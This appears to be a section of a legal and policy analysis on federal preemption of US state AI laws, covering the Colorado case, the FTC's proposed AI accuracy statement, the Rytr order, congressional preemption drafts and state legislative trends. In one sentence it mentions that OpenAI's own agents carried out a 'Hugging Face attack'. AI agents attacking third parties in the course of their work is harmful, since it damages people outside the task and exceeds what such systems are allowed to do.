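| The FTC explains when Section 5 overrides state AI laws | It proposed a statement on July 1, which was still only a proposal in mid-August |

Andy Jung, a lawyer at TechFreedom, reviewed most of this record for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. The department's first case concerned Colorado's AI law, the only state AI law that the executive order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). On April 24 the department moved to join xAI's case against Colorado, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later the court blocked enforcement, and legislators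 have since replaced the law with a narrower one.

The Colorado result is weak evidence of how courts would treat the frontier laws. The attorney general had agreed to the pause before the court acted, and the Justice Department mainly argued that the law forced companies to discriminate. That argument does not obviously apply to a duty to publish a safety framework. xAI's complaints about vagueness and the burden on interstate commerce would apply more easily. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected an interstate-commerce challenge to a California pork law, even though producers in other states bore much of the cost. A state could offer a similar defense of a frontier AI law that treats local and outside developers alike.

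New York's RAISE Act may still become a target. Two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, asked the Commerce Department in February to add it to the list, S&P Global Market Intelligence reported. A state whose law is listed could lose part of an estimated $21 billion in leftover broadband money. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* points out that the broadband statute does not mention AI or expressly allow such a condition, so a state that lost money would have good grounds to sue.

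### The FTC's accuracy statement

The FTC's proposed statement uses its power over deception. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the reasoning:

1. AI companies lead users to expect truthful and accurate answers, as far as the technology allows.
2. A company that secretly steers answers toward some other goal therefore deceives its users.
3. If a state law required such steering, a company that obeyed it would violate Section 5.
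4. The federal law would then override the state law to the extent of the conflict.

The FTC approved the proposal 2–0 and used Colorado's law as its example. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a joint comment on the proposal with 20 other attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois.

The frontier laws fit this theory badly. They require developers to publish frameworks, follow them and report incidents, and none of these duties makes a model give a false answer. A model that openly refuses to explain how to make a weapon has not deceived the user. Arnold & Porter's lawyers think transparency and risk-management laws can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure. They also note that the FTC could argue that a state law obstructs federal policy even without directly conflicting with it. That argument seems weak against a law that mostly makes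 companies disclose more.

The FTC would also face the objection that its standards are unclear, as it did in its data-security cases. Arnold & Porter expects the industry to complain that the proposal does not clearly define "accuracy", "objectivity" or "ideological objectives". Under *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself whether Section 5 overrides a state law.

### Rytr and the FTC's current AI policy

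The FTC has also narrowed the kinds of AI cases it will bring. Rytr sells an AI writing tool that could produce consumer reviews. In 2024 the commissioners voted 3–2 to accuse the company of unfairness and of giving users the means to deceive, and Rytr agreed to an order barring it from offering any service for generating reviews. On December 22, 2025, the FTC's only two commissioners set that order aside, though Rytr had not asked them to. They wrote that the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review or that Rytr knew of any, and that possible misuse of a tool is not enough to violate Section 5.

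That result made sense for a writing tool whose feared misuse was fake reviews. It is less convincing as a general rule for AI, because a model that could help someone build a weapon may pose the kind of rare but grave harm that the FTC found unfair in the International Harvester case.

If a state accused a developer of unfairness because a criminal might misuse its model, the developer could cite the Rytr decision, since state consumer protection laws draw on federal interpretations. A judge might give the decision more weight than a consent order, because the commissioners explained why they thought Rytr had not broken the law. The decision would be less useful to OpenAI, because its own agents carried out the Hugging Face attack.

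Rytr also shows that a standard an agency builds from settlements is easy to reverse. Two commissioners abandoned a theory of liability in one vote, without needing a court to agree. A newly elected attorney general could drop a predecessor's theories about AI safeguards just as easily.

The FTC still pursues false claims about AI. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) calls this a "dual approach" and gives several examples. The agency accused Workado of overstating how accurately its software could detect AI-written text. It also accused three companies of falsely claiming that the AI advertising service they sold listened to consumers' conversations through their devices. According to the FTC, the companies were actually reselling email lists at a markup.

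A developer that lied about its safety tests would fit the same pattern. A state case about a broken safety promise therefore conflicts much less with current federal policy than one that blames a developer for what its users might do.

### Preemption in Congress

Congress has much broader power than the agencies to override state AI laws. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry. The main attempts at preemption have not become law:

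- In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. The Senate rejected it 99–1.
- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would override conflicting state laws.
- In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would block state regulation aimed specifically at AI model development for three years.
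- In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The Great American AI Act would probably suspend much of the three frontier laws, because they govern how developers assess and manage risk while building models. But the draft would not suspend state laws "of general applicability" or those about how companies deploy or use AI. California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's older unfair competition and nuisance laws, so it could probably continue even if much of the state's frontier law were suspended.

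A House commission on AI rejected the draft as a basis for talks, and Anthropic has argued for interpreting preemption narrowly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The Senate draft would remove state AI laws and create a federal general duty of care like the ones that California's governor vetoed and New York repealed. Someone would then have to decide what "care" means for a frontier model. If Congress also gave a federal agency power to block releases, the agency could set conditions before a model came out, which the FTC could never do for a company's data security.

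Szóka and colleagues propose that Congress stop states from applying their own consumer protection laws to AI and instead let state attorneys general enforce Section 5 in federal court. A state would have to give the FTC 30 days' notice and share its evidence, and the FTC could take over the case. States generally could not seek civil penalties for novel practices, because companies would not have had fair notice.

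The differences among the orders against Illuminate give this call for consistency some support. But the plan would remove the penalties that give attorneys general more power than the FTC in a first case. It would also let the FTC take control of a state's lawsuit while the agency is narrowing its own AI enforcement.

### Whether states will fill the gap

States have kept passing AI laws despite federal pressure. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 by July 1, slightly fewer than the 121 at the same point in 2025. Republican states were nearly as active as Democratic ones. Among states where one party controls the governorship and both legislative chambers, 61% of Republican states and 69% of Democratic states had enacted an AI law.

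The threat to broadband funding had no clear effect either. States that had passed AI laws by July had an average of $742 million from the program, compared with $921 million for the others, which might suggest that states with more to lose held back. But Brennen calculated that the difference would reverse, to $874 million against $780 million, once California passed an AI law, and Governor Newsom signed two in September.

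Other figures are a reason for more caution. Only 29 states had enacted an AI law by July, down from 39 a year earlier. Many of the new laws cover subjects that the executive order said the federal government should leave to the states, such as child safety and data centers. Brennen thinks the order may have influenced that choice, though chatbots and data centers would have attracted attention anyway. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, like the one the administration attacked in Colorado, had almost entirely collapsed.

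State regulation of frontier AI has spread slowly. In 2026, only Illinois passed a full frontier law, while Connecticut adopted just the whistleblower protections. The slow spread is less of a problem for enforcement because there are few developers and the laws of three large states already cover them. But with so few laws, Congress could displace most of this legislation by overriding three statutes.

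Brennen reports that the administration still opposes state frontier AI laws but has restricted or delayed the release of some leading models on national-security grounds. That makes it harder to argue that these models need no oversight, but the administration can still argue that the oversight should be federal.

So far, federal pressure has probably done more to discourage new AI laws than to stop attorneys general from acting. Colorado's attorney general paused enforcement of the state's AI law within a day of the Justice Department's intervention, but the administration had singled out that law. Less than seven months later, Bonta sued OpenAI under general statutes, which are harder for the federal government to attack as AI regulation. A state that wants to avoid a preemption fight has good reason to use general statutes too, though those cases won't define the terms of its frontier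 law.
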